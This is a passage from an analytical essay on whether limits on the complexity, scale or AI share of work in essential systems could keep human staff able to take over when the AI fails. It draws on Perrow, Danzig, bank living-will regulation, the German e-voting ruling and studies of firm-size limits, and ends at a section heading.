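People were reviewing more code than before, yet the number of changes that no colleague had reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers checked most of those changes. If this company lost its AI, its staff would have to maintain a lot of code that few of them had ever looked at.

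The flat share of reversals can't show whether they could do so, because a change can work well without anyone on the staff understanding it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture how easy the code is to maintain, and they cite research on both sides. Some studies found that AI-written code creates later problems and weakens developers' understanding. But in an experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who extended a small application without AI did about as well whether or not its original developers had used AI.

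AI's effect on output was also much larger in newer parts of the code (44%) than in parts from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). Staff are least likely to have worked on the newer code without AI.

Even without AI, systems can grow beyond what their staff can manage, as Microsoft's outage in November showed. Google's *Simplicity*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, says that software grows more complex unless someone works to prevent it. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames November's outages partly on AI hype and engineers' declining skills, and admits approving code without checking it properly. That admission is believable, but the published accounts of the Microsoft and FAA failures point to other causes.

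AI probably helps software grow faster than people can keep up with. There is much less evidence about hospitals, banks or factories.

### When training is not enough

In Gan and Gan's model, the cost of keeping staff in practice looked affordable. Speed is a firmer limit on what staff can take over, because no amount of practice would let a person balance a power grid by hand within milliseconds.

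The volume of work also limits whether people can take over when AI fails. In the earlier staffing example, 100 people could handle every urgent case by hand if each did 30 a day. If AI let the office handle ten times as many cases without hiring anyone, each person would have to do 300 urgent cases a day by hand during a failure. That is one every 96 seconds, which no amount of training would make possible.

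Organisations can add people to some jobs more easily than to others. Gan and Gan describe a large AI research conference where submissions rose by 60% in a year. Its pool of reviewers more than doubled after it began requiring authors to review, but the number of senior reviewers, who assess the reviewers' reports, rose by only 32%. An organisation that plans to bring in extra people during an outage could similarly run short of supervisors.

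It is harder to say when a system becomes too intricate to understand. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that could affect each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. But if the 100 parts are in ten groups of ten, and each group connects to the others through a single part, only 495 pairs remain. Layout can therefore matter more than size. After Google moved many of its services onto one standard platform, its developers could run hundreds of them without much help from reliability specialists.

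A design flaw can make a system impossible to take over. Google once found that two of its internal directories depended on each other. Programs used the first to find each other's addresses, but it needed the second to find its own servers, and the second needed the first. Nobody noticed while both were running, but after a complete shutdown neither could have started. Engineers fixed this by storing a short list of addresses on every machine. Neither more training nor a cap on the system's size would have helped.

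Training therefore cannot prepare people to handle work beyond a certain speed or volume. Nobody has measured the limit for intricacy, and good design can probably raise it considerably.

### Whether a limit is the only alternative

An organisation can keep a fallback even when its normal service is too complex for its staff to understand, provided its minimum service is much simpler. Staff then need to understand only the minimum service. For example, a bank whose staff can't follow its fraud model can still approve small payments without it.

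This works only if the minimum service can run without the rest of the system. If the payment system refuses any transaction that lacks a score from the fraud model, the simple rule is useless. The argument for limits is therefore strongest for essential services and whatever they can't run without, and weak for something like a shop's chatbot, however complex it is.

### Abandoning some systems and shrinking others

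Perrow made the best-known proposal in the last chapter of *Normal Accidents* (1984). He compared technologies by how much catastrophic harm they could cause and how costly it would be to use something else.

| Perrow's recommendation | His reason | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefit | Nuclear weapons and nuclear power |
| Restrict | Society needs the technology or expects large benefits, but the risks call for strict controls | Shipping and research on recombinant DNA |
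| Tolerate and improve | The technology partly corrects itself, and modest effort would make it safer | Chemical plants, aviation, mining, dams and cars |

The same two questions are useful for AI. A hospital might abandon an AI that controls drug pumps if a nurse and a simple pump would do nearly as well, but keep one that finds tumours doctors miss.

Whether to ban a complex system depends heavily on how harmful the alternative is. Later comparisons attribute far fewer deaths per unit of electricity to nuclear power than to coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A country that had followed Perrow and replaced nuclear power with coal would probably have lost more lives. Someone who wants to ban a complex AI system should likewise count the errors people would make without it.

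In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow proposed making targets smaller by spreading out people, economic power and dangerous materials, because disasters, accidents and attacks do the most damage where these are concentrated. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, Washington's main sewage works replaced its large tanks of chlorine gas with liquid bleach. The plant still treated the same sewage, but a leak could no longer send a toxic cloud over the city.

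For AI, limiting scale could mean having fewer hospitals rely on any one system. This would reduce the number of patients a single failure could affect, but it would not by itself help the staff of any one hospital take over when the system fails.

### Stripping systems down

Security specialists reached similar proposals by thinking about attackers. *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014) argues that the United States should give up some benefits of digital technology to make its most important systems safer. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, recommends removing functions that a system doesn't need, keeping people and non-digital parts in it, adding alternatives with different designs, and making it fail gradually. *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That* (Danzig, 2015) adds that digital systems create a common point of failure for processes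 that used to be independent.

According to the summary in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig wanted these rules to cover only systems whose weakness could stop the country from making or carrying out fundamental security decisions, including some private systems. He also wanted regulators to set the required result and let operators choose the means, because technology changes so quickly.

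Setting a result in this way suggests two kinds of limit for AI. A structural limit caps a countable feature, such as a system's size, its number of connections or the share of work AI does. A performance limit lets the system grow only while its staff can show they can run the minimum service without AI. Danzig prefers setting results to prescribing means, which fits a performance limit better.

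In *Security at Extreme Scales*, Grosse (2019) wanted nuclear command systems restructured to be "many orders of magnitude smaller", because sceptics could not otherwise verify that they are secure. Grosse's measures of size include the lines of code, the number of authors and the other software the system depends on.

AI may strengthen the security case for smaller systems. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, who reasons that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unneeded code becomes that much more of a liability. The figures are an assumption. Removing unneeded code also leaves staff with less to understand.

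### Keeping older methods alive

The Hoover Institution's *A Rubicon* (2018), by the security specialist Daniel Geer, argues that complexity hides how much systems depend on each other. A backup copy can stop a chain of failures that began with a random fault, but it can make things worse if an attacker caused the failure, because whoever can break one copy can usually break the others. Geer concludes that a country has a duty to reduce single points of failure and to keep ways of operating that won't all fail for the same reason.

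Non-digital methods are the obvious backups for digital systems. In an extract from the paper published on Lawfare, Geer warns that if non-digital methods disappear, everyone will become more dependent on everyone else, and people who avoid digital technology will live almost outside society. Sweden's effort to preserve cash follows similar reasoning. Keeping both means society has to pay for two systems, although it needs only one on most days.

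The United States has funded research into this approach for its power grid. Congress enacted the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in December 2019. According to SC Media's *King slips legislation protecting grid from cyberattacks into 2020 defense authorization bill*, the Act was partly a response to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, where manual technology had limited the damage. The Act set up a two-year programme at national laboratories to find new weaknesses and test ways of isolating the most critical controls. The options included "analog and nondigital control systems", according to Utility Dive.

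ExecutiveGov reports that the Senate's version provided $10 million for the programme and $1.5 million for a working group. These are very small sums for a national grid. Energy companies took part voluntarily, according to a U.S. Congress committee report, and no utility had to replace anything. The Act also called for a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022. Simpler design is one of the strategy's principles, but the strategy is only guidance.

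### Limiting the AI's share of the work

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) is a more recent proposal, aimed at AI, for a test that an organisation applies to each role before automating it. Automating the role must first offer a net benefit of at least 15%. The organisation then scores four risks from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation.

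| Risk | What happens at 0.70 or above |
|---|---|
| Loss of unwritten knowledge | A person keeps the role |
| Loss of resilience | A person keeps the role |
| Exposure to regulation | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | A person decides and AI assists |

In the paper's made-up examples, a company would automate invoice entry but keep people in charge of sorting technical incidents, which has a resilience score of 0.82. A role that passes all four tests can still fail a final check on the weighted average of its four scores.

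The test also applies to whole processes, because a series of sensible decisions can leave nobody able to run the process. If automated tasks account for 80% or more of a process's working minutes, the organisation gets a warning, unless the law requires a person to take part in at least one task.

That exception is a serious weakness. In one example, AI handles four of the five tasks in issuing a loan, and a person supervises the fifth because a legal rule requires it. This supervision removes the warning, even though supervising one task doesn't teach anyone to do the other four.

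The resilience score has a similar problem. Only 35% of it depends on whether there is a manual fallback and how much downtime the service can tolerate, so a role that nobody could do by hand may pass. One such role in the paper passes with a score of 0.61, though its exposure to regulation then requires a supervisor. For an essential service, it would be safer to require a working fallback separately, so that good scores elsewhere can't outweigh the lack of one.

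The researchers, who work at Santander bank's AI laboratory, chose the test's weights and thresholds by consensus and have not yet reported how well it predicts real outcomes. They also assume that the resilience risk falls each year as AI improves, but Gan and Gan show that better AI can leave staff less able to take over.

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) recommends against fully automating a task if workers need to keep the ability to do it by hand. This rule is simpler to apply, but the organisation still has to decide which abilities it needs.

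### What each proposal would limit

| Feature limited | Proposal | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Perrow's smaller targets; Grosse's smaller command systems | One AI system may serve only a certain number of hospitals |
| Connections | Danzig's separate systems; Geer's independent ways of operating | The AI that sorts patients can't change drug orders |
| Speed | Delays before irreversible actions, from *The Law of Stop* | Large transfers wait an hour |
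| AI's share of the work | Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' warning at 80% | People handle at least a fifth of claims |
| Rate of change | He and colleagues' targets for human review | New code waits until someone has read it |

Limits on connections and on the AI's share of the work look most useful for an organisation that wants a fallback. Fewer connections make it easier to switch off one AI without losing everything else, and people stay in practice when the AI does less of the work. A speed limit gives staff time to act, but they still need to know what to do.

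A strict limit on the rate of change could still allow growth. If the software company had required people to review 89% of changes, as they used to, its reviewers could have kept up with about 2.4 times the old volume instead of 3.1 times.

No law in force appears to cap the complexity of AI-run systems. The EU AI Act comes closest to a size rule, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it doesn't forbid such models. The amount of training is also a poor measure of how intricate a hospital's own system is. *The Law of Stop* notes that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated checkpoints for AI capabilities. These checkpoints would affect how fast companies develop models, but not what their customers build with them.

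Companies may not limit complexity enough on their own, because the people who add it often don't have to deal with the problems it causes. Google makes this point about its own engineers and suggests reserving around 10% of project time for simplification. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, goes much further and recommends barring producers who break its proposed standards from making or distributing technology. It concedes that making "fewer, better things" is much harder than recommending it.

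### Organisations that run complex systems safely

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, in work that became known as high-reliability theory. They attributed these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks, and letting whoever is closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting a hazard on the deck.

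This is good evidence against any fixed limit on what people can run. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of US nuclear weapons and questioned how much this evidence shows. He found many near misses in an organisation that took safety very seriously, so a long record without a disaster may be partly due to luck. He judged that Perrow's theory explained the near misses better.

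The carriers also differ from an AI-run office in that their crews land aircraft by the old methods all the time, so ordinary work keeps them in practice. High-reliability theory therefore offers little reassurance about an organisation whose AI does nearly everything. It suggests that people can run a very complex system if they keep doing a large part of the work, which supports limiting the AI's share of the work more than the system's size.

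### Whether a simple system can handle a complicated world

Another objection comes from cybernetics, the study of control. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to handle. If each response turns different disturbances into different results, then

number of possible results ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

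Suppose a hospital faces 120 kinds of problem and its staff have 30 different responses. At best, they can reduce the outcomes to four kinds. To treat every patient as usual, the hospital needs 120 responses, and AI may be the only affordable way to provide them. Simplifying the system would leave staff with too few responses.

But the hospital can also accept four results, such as treating a patient normally, treating them later, sending them elsewhere or cancelling their treatment. Or it can take fewer kinds of patient, so that 30 responses are enough. A minimum service does both. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out a simpler system, but it does show what such a system gives up.

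Some of the variety also comes from the system itself. A hospital can't control which illnesses people have, but it can prevent a fault in its booking software from affecting its laboratory. Removing the connection between them gives staff fewer problems to deal with and takes no treatment away from patients.

### Many small systems or one large one

Splitting a system up can make failures more frequent. A large provider can afford better engineers and night staff, while a small one may have a single technician.

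Suppose one large system fails once every ten years, and ten small systems replace it, each serving a tenth of its users and failing once every five years. On average, there would be two small outages a year instead of one large outage a decade, and each user would lose service twice as often.

The small systems would still be the better choice if the large outage did more than 20 times as much harm as a small one. That is possible for hospitals, because neighbouring hospitals can take patients when one fails, but not when all ten fail at once. If the ten systems fail independently and each outage lasts a day, two will be down on the same day only about once in 200 years. Such disproportionate harm is less likely for a service such as a streaming site, where disappointing ten times as many users does roughly ten times the harm.

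All this depends on the small systems not sharing an AI model or a supplier, so a cap on size would also need a rule about shared suppliers.

### Using AI to simplify systems or back them up

AI might remove the need for limits by making systems simpler. Google once tried to replace the software that manages its computers with a cleaner design, but gave up on a full switch because moving thousands of services would have taken years. AI could greatly reduce the work involved in such a move. It could also explain old code to new staff and find connections that nobody knew about.

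So far, the evidence that organisations use AI to simplify their systems is weak. At the company He and colleagues studied, maintenance changes, which include cleaning up code, grew about as fast as other changes, but the company's code still expanded from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026. When AI makes code quick to write, a company can easily add more than it removes, so it may need a target for simplification as well as one for output.

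A second AI could also take over when the main one fails. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If one in ten failures affects both, because they share a cloud provider or have the same flaw, that rises to more than nine hours. Shared failures would then cause most of the downtime, so making the backup more independent would help more than making it slightly more reliable.

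An organisation could run a small, older model on its own computers and give it only the urgent part of the work, such as sorting patients or payments. Its staff could also save copies of the model, so a supplier could not change it without their knowledge. This may be the best fallback for work that people can't do fast enough or in sufficient volume. The organisation would still need people who can tell when the model is wrong.

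## Setting a limit that can be checked

Regulators have to measure a system's complexity before they can limit it, and there is no agreed way to do so. In 2001 the physicist Seth Lloyd listed about forty proposed measures, most of which suit mathematical objects better than organizations such as hospitals. An inspector needs something simpler to count, but the obvious candidates all miss something important and are easy to manipulate.

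### Why complexity is hard to count

The number of components in a system depends on what counts as a component. If engineers repackage a payment service's 40 small programs as 8 larger ones, the count falls by four-fifths, but the service does exactly what it did before and its staff understand it no better. A simple count also includes a calculator and a language model as one component each, though the language model is far more complex.

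Repackaging parts lowers a count of possible links even more than it lowers a count of parts. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so repackaging the payment service from 40 parts into 8 cuts the count from 780 to 28. Most possible links don't matter, and counting pairs misses failures that need three conditions at once, like Microsoft's in November. Counting only the links that exist is difficult because the organisation's own diagrams often omit the most dangerous ones, such as two programs relying on the same outside model.

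The time a new employee takes to become competent is a more relevant measure for a fallback, because it depends on how hard people find the system. But it mostly reflects normal running, which a newcomer may handle well after three months without ever having seen a failure. An AI assistant can also make newcomers look competent sooner, and an employer can shorten the time by splitting one job into ten narrow ones, which leaves nobody who understands the whole.

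Volume per person is easy to calculate from ordinary records. In the earlier staffing example, 100 people and an AI handle 10,000 cases a day. That is 100 cases per person, five times what someone can do by hand. But this figure doesn't reflect how urgent the cases are, and the office could lower it by counting managers and contractors as staff. A better figure is the number of urgent cases per trained person, which is 30 a day, compared with the 20 each can handle without the AI. Someone has to test the staff without the AI to find out how many they can handle, so a rule based on that number is already a performance limit.

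### Capping a feature or testing a result

A regulator has to do different work for a structural limit, which caps a countable feature, than for a performance limit, which tests what staff can do without AI.

| | Structural limit | Performance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Example | One AI system may serve at most six hospitals | A pharmacy may take on another hospital only after its staff pass an AI-off drill |
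| What the regulator has to do | Choose a number, define what counts towards it and inspect records | Define the minimum service, observe drills and judge the results |
| How an organisation can evade it | Merge or relabel parts, or move them to a supplier | Pick the best staff, rehearse a known scenario or get the minimum lowered |
| Room for growth | None beyond the cap, however capable the staff | As much as the staff can support |

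A performance limit is better for most services, because it rewards an organisation that trains its people or simplifies its system. The regulator needs much more time to check it, because that means watching a three-day drill instead of reading a register.

Structural limits are still useful where a test would come too late or reveal too little. A regulator can apply a limit before anyone builds the system, and can cap how many hospitals rely on one AI, since no hospital's own drill would reveal the danger of that shared reliance. Regulators can also use a simple count to decide who has to take a performance test, which is roughly how US law treats large banks.

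### Banks that must show they could be wound down

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, requires large banking groups to write "living wills", plans that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously harming the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, review the plans together.

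Whether a bank must file a plan depends on its size, which the law doesn't cap. The threshold was $50 billion in assets in 2016 and is now $250 billion for most banks. If the two agencies reject a plan and the bank doesn't fix it in time, they can demand more capital or restrict the bank's growth and activities. If the plan still isn't fixed two years after that, they can force the bank to sell parts of itself.

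In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) records. The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Each agency also rejected one other plan on its own, so Citigroup's was the only plan that neither rejected.

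Four of the five then fixed their plans, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three deficiencies. The other two concerned how it divided itself into separate companies and how it would keep shared services running. In December the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). The agencies threatened to freeze the size of some of its businesses next.

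Wells Fargo submitted a better plan in March 2017, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on April 24, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017) reports. The sanctions had lasted just over four months. (The better-known cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, from 2018, was a response to consumer abuses.)

This shows that regulators can restrict a very large company for failing such a test, and that the company may then act quickly. The plans themselves are untested, because none of the eight banks has failed since. Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, which both collapsed in 2023, also had wind-down plans, but neither bank followed its plan, as Gould (2026) points out. Gould, who supervises national banks as US Comptroller of the Currency and used to draft such plans professionally, considers them the product of a compliance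 exercise and of little use in a crisis.

Gould also complains that banks reorganised their companies to satisfy the regulators. People who want simpler systems can cite this complaint as some of the best evidence that the rule changed how banks were organised, not just their paperwork.

The regulators have been moving from documents to tests. Insured banks must include a list of key employees in a separate set of plans for the FDIC. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Hill, who heads the FDIC, says he thinks this list is less useful than a bank's ability to produce an accurate one on the day it fails. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed dropping more than half of what those plans must contain and concentrating on operational information, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*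 (2026).

A rule for AI could rely on tests from the start, because a hospital can have its staff work without an AI for three days, whereas a bank can't go through bankruptcy for practice. Bank supervision is harder to copy. Large US banks have permanent teams of supervisors who know them well, while a water or hospital regulator may have nobody who has ever watched a drill with the AI turned off.

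### Voting computers that citizens could not check

A German court set a limit based on what ordinary people can understand. Voters in 39 of the 299 constituencies used voting computers in the 2005 federal election, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The machines recorded votes only electronically, so voters couldn't see whether their vote had been stored correctly, and poll workers could only read off the totals.

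On March 3, 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on two complaints about electronic voting machines. It held that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". NDI's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* explains that one reason was that a software error or fraud could have very wide effects.

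The machines had passed an official inspection. According to the Federal Returning Officer, the interior ministry had to approve their construction and use. But the court did not accept approval by experts as a substitute for a check by citizens. It also did not consider fast results a requirement for a democratic election, according to *Federal Constitutional Court Stops Electronic Voting Roulette* (2009) by the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that had campaigned against the machines.

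The 2005 result stood because there was no evidence that the machines had miscounted, but the court didn't need such evidence to rule them out for future elections. The Dutch government, by contrast, suspended electronic voting after hackers had tampered with similar machines in 2006, as EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* reports. The German ruling doesn't ban every voting machine, and might allow one that also prints a paper vote for people to check and count, but German federal elections have stayed on paper.

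The court's standard, "without special expert knowledge", is close to the idea of ordinary staff, and the court did not cap the number of parts or lines of code. A very complicated machine could meet the standard if its result were easy to check. But Germany could give up its voting computers easily because 260 constituencies were already using paper. A health service that had relied on AI for ten years to read its scans would have no such alternative ready.

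The same standard, applied strictly, would ban most AI, since not even experts can follow a large language model's calculation step by step. A looser version would require staff to be able to check the results, for example by rereading a sample of scans. That would help them notice when the AI is wrong, but it wouldn't enable them to take over its work. Anyone who can check a count of paper votes can also do the counting, but a loan officer who can check 20 of an AI's decisions can't necessarily make 500 a day.

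### A performance limit for a hospital pharmacy

Suppose a central pharmacy checks 6,000 prescriptions a day for six hospitals. An AI looks for wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, and the 40 pharmacists on duty deal with whatever it flags. Doctors mark 1,800 of the prescriptions as urgent, 300 from each hospital. As a minimum service, the regulator requires the pharmacy to check every urgent prescription within two hours, with at most one serious error per thousand.

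To test this, the pharmacists on the normal rota check urgent prescriptions for 72 hours without seeing the AI's output. The AI still handles routine prescriptions, catches the pharmacists' errors and takes over any urgent prescription they can't reach in time. The pharmacists make three serious errors in 4,840 checks, which is within the limit, but they slow down as they tire.

| Day | Checks per pharmacist | Urgent prescriptions checked in time | Share of the minimum service |
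|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1,800 | 100% |
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 | 89% |
| 3 | 36 | 1,440 | 80% |

The pharmacy fails, although it would have passed a one-day drill. It now has four options, and it should plan each of them to be sufficient for the third day.

| Option | What the pharmacy would need |
|---|---|
| More trained staff | 1,800 ÷ 36 = 50 pharmacists on duty, ten more than now |
| A simpler system | Printed dose tables and shorter forms that let each pharmacist do 45 checks even on day 3 |
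| A divided system | Two different AIs, each serving three hospitals, so that one failure leaves 900 urgent prescriptions, enough work for 25 pharmacists |
| Lower volume | Four hospitals instead of six, since 1,440 ÷ 300 = 4.8 |

Dividing the system works only if the two AIs use different models from different suppliers, and if pharmacists from one half can help the other.

The rule allows the pharmacy to grow. With 40 pharmacists who can each do 36 checks, and 30% of prescriptions urgent, the pharmacy can accept 40 × 36 ÷ 0.3 = 4,800 prescriptions a day. Every extra pharmacist who can work at that rate lets it accept another 120. A structural cap of 4,800 would be equally strict today, but hiring and training people would not raise it.

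A regulator could enforce the rule in stages, as the bank regulators do. The pharmacy might have six months to fix the problem and could not take on a seventh hospital during that time. If it failed again, it would have to give up hospitals until it passed. The bank law's two-year wait before forced sales seems too long for a service whose patients have no working fallback in the meantime.

The regulator could also reward success. Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) reports that the FDIC plans to charge large banks less for deposit insurance if they show that the agency could quickly get into their data and systems. A discount is easier to introduce than a cut in size, but an organisation can decide that the discount isn't worth the trouble.

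### How such a rule goes wrong

An organisation may prepare so thoroughly for one scenario that passing it is little evidence that it could handle another. For example, bank regulators tested Citigroup's ability to unwind its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices) under conditions that differed from those in the bank's own plan. They found "material limitations", NBC Connecticut reports, and found weaknesses at three other large banks in the same review.

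All four banks had fixed these weaknesses by May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). In the later review, the agencies also asked Citigroup to adapt its plan to an unexpected shortage of money, and the Federal Reserve (2026) told the bank that it had done so. Changing the scenario had uncovered a problem that was not visible in the written plan. The pharmacy's regulator could similarly choose the date and shift, compare the staff on duty with an ordinary week's rota, and add an unannounced fault.

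Regulators should publish the pass mark in advance and describe any problems they find clearly enough for a bank to fix them. Gould says the agencies rejected the five plans in 2016 for failing to meet expectations they had never published. *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agencies expressed doubts about whether American Express's plan was feasible, but found no formal deficiency in it or in 14 other large banks' plans. Gould voted against sending that feedback because it told the bank to address significant concerns without detailing them, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026).

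Regulators may also hesitate to fail anyone. In 2024 the FDIC judged Citigroup's weakness serious enough to reject its plan, but the Federal Reserve did not. When the two disagree, the milder finding applies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). This protects a bank from one overzealous agency, but it also lets one lenient agency prevent a rejection. If a rule for AI requires two regulators to agree, it should specify which finding applies when they don't.

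The easiest way to pass is to lower the minimum. If the doctors relabelled 360 of the 1,800 urgent prescriptions as routine, the pharmacy would meet its target on all three days with the same staff and AI. Some of those prescriptions might be able to wait, so the regulator can't simply forbid relabelling. It could ask doctors with no stake in the result to review a sample of the relabelled prescriptions, and after every real outage it could check whether patients were harmed while waiting for a "routine" prescription.

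A passing result also goes out of date. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC warned Citigroup that changes in a bank's activities and structure affect how easily it can be wound down, yet the largest banks file wind-down plans only every two years. AI-run services can change faster. The software company that He and colleagues studied roughly tripled its volume of code changes in just over a year.

Suppose the pharmacy hires ten more pharmacists and passes the drill with 50 on duty. If its volume then grows by 2% a month, it will need 64 a year later, but its certificate will still be based on the old volume. The regulator could therefore require a new drill every year, and also whenever volume rises by a tenth, the number of trained staff falls by a tenth, or a supplier replaces the model. For small changes between drills, the pharmacy could recalculate its permitted volume from its current staff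 and their last measured speed.

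## What limits would cost in growth and capability

A regulator who can check compliance with a limit still has to decide whether the limit is worth the lost growth and capability. Nobody has measured that loss for AI, because no country has limited AI to keep services workable by hand. But governments have often limited the size of businesses for other reasons, and economists have measured the economic losses from some of those limits.

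### What limits on the size of firms have cost

India began reserving some manufactured products for small producers in 1967, hoping to create jobs. The list grew from 47 products to more than 1,000 by 1996. By 1999 a small producer could own at most 10 million rupees' worth of plant and machinery. Larger factories that already made a reserved product could keep making it, but could expand only if they exported most of their output. The government started removing products from the list in large numbers in 1997 and removed the last in 2015.

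Products came off the list in different years, so *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) could compare factories whose product had just come off with factories whose product had not. It used government surveys of about 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007. About a quarter of the factories made a reserved product at the start.

| Factories | Change in jobs after removal | Change in output |
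|---|---|---|
| New producers of the product | +8% | +26% |
| Existing producers above the size cap | +4% | +5% |
| Existing producers below the cap | −6% | −6% |

Removing products from the list was associated with about 6% more factory jobs in the average district, though some of those workers may have come from unregistered workshops. The policy had protected the smallest factories but held back total employment, which it was meant to raise. The evidence is fairly strong, because products about to come off the list had not been growing unusually fast, and Martin and colleagues found no effect when they assigned false removal dates to other products at random.

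France doesn't cap the size of firms, but it makes growing past 49 employees more expensive. A firm with 50 or more must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and send the labour ministry detailed reports, so many firms stop at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used this clustering to estimate the cost of the rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so the surplus just below 50 employees and the shortage above it show how much firms will give up to avoid the rules.

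They estimated that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of its national output (GDP), partly because about 140,000 jobs disappear. If wages could fall freely, the cost would be only 1.3% of GDP. Nearly all of that is the time and money firms spend on complying, while the output lost because firms stay too small is 0.02% of GDP. These estimates exclude any benefits, such as fewer accidents. If the results carry over to an AI limit, inspections and paperwork could cost more than the limit itself, so a regulator should keep both light.

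In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen estimate that the same French rules also reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers growth from about 1.7% to 1.6% a year. After 50 years, this would leave output about 5% lower. Only small improvements were lost, because firms that did cross the threshold tried to make it worthwhile with a bigger invention.

A general model gives larger estimates. Guner, Ventura and Xu (2008), in *Macroeconomic implications of size-dependent policies*, built a simplified US economy and taxed its large workplaces until the average workplace shrank by 20%. Output fell by as much as 8.1%. People's welfare, measured as lost consumption, fell by at most 1.5%, and by much less when the tax was on labour instead of capital. The loss can therefore depend as much on how a government limits size as on how strict the limit is.

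These policies counted machinery or employees and did not test whether staff could run the business by hand, so they are a better guide to the cost of structural limits than to the cost of performance limits.

The French rules make hiring a fiftieth employee expensive, which could make a fallback harder to keep. Aghion and colleagues found that the rules also steered inventors towards labour-saving technology. An AI rule that added a burden for each employee could make firms more dependent on AI.

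### How a human step slows the rest

AI adds a cost that these studies don't cover. When AI does most of a job very quickly, any part that must stay at human speed holds up the whole. Suppose people need a share *m* of the time a job takes by hand for steps that a rule reserves for them, and AI does everything else *k* times faster. Then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*) ÷ *k*)

For example, a job might take people 100 hours. If the rule requires them to do 10% of it (*m* = 10%) and AI does the rest 20 times faster (*k* = 20), the human part takes 10 hours and the AI's part takes 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 hours. The total is 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times faster, whereas without the rule the job would be 20 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit on the speedup Amdahl's law.

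| Share kept at human speed | AI 5 times faster | AI 20 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2% | 4.6 | 14.5 | 33.6 | 50 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |

The same rule causes a larger loss of speed as AI improves. Keeping 10% of the work at human speed gives up 29% of the possible speed if AI is 5 times faster than people, but 91% if it is 100 times faster. A loss that seems small when a regulator adopts a limit may grow, so the regulator should recalculate it regularly.

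The formula applies when the steps follow one another. An insurer could have people do a tenth of the work on every claim, or handle one claim in ten from start to finish. Both options take the same number of human hours and give the same average time per claim. But if people handle whole claims, nine in ten customers never wait for a person, and the staff practise the entire job. That prepares them to take over when the AI fails much better than clicking "approve" on every claim would.

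In practice, the human step is often checking the AI's work. About three-quarters of new code at Google is now AI-generated and approved by engineers, according to Singh and colleagues. If writing code used to take 90% of the time and checking it 10%, and AI writes it 20 times faster, checking takes up 69% of the new total. Managers who want to go faster will therefore try to shorten the checking first.

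*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many firms will skip human checks. More computing power makes automation cheaper, but checking stays expensive because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to show. Firms then have a strong reason to use unverified AI output, and hidden risks build up. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved in this direction, with people reviewing a smaller share of its changes. A rule that requires human checking will therefore be hardest to enforce where checking costs most, which is also where firms are most likely to skip it without a rule.

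### Slow tasks and economic growth

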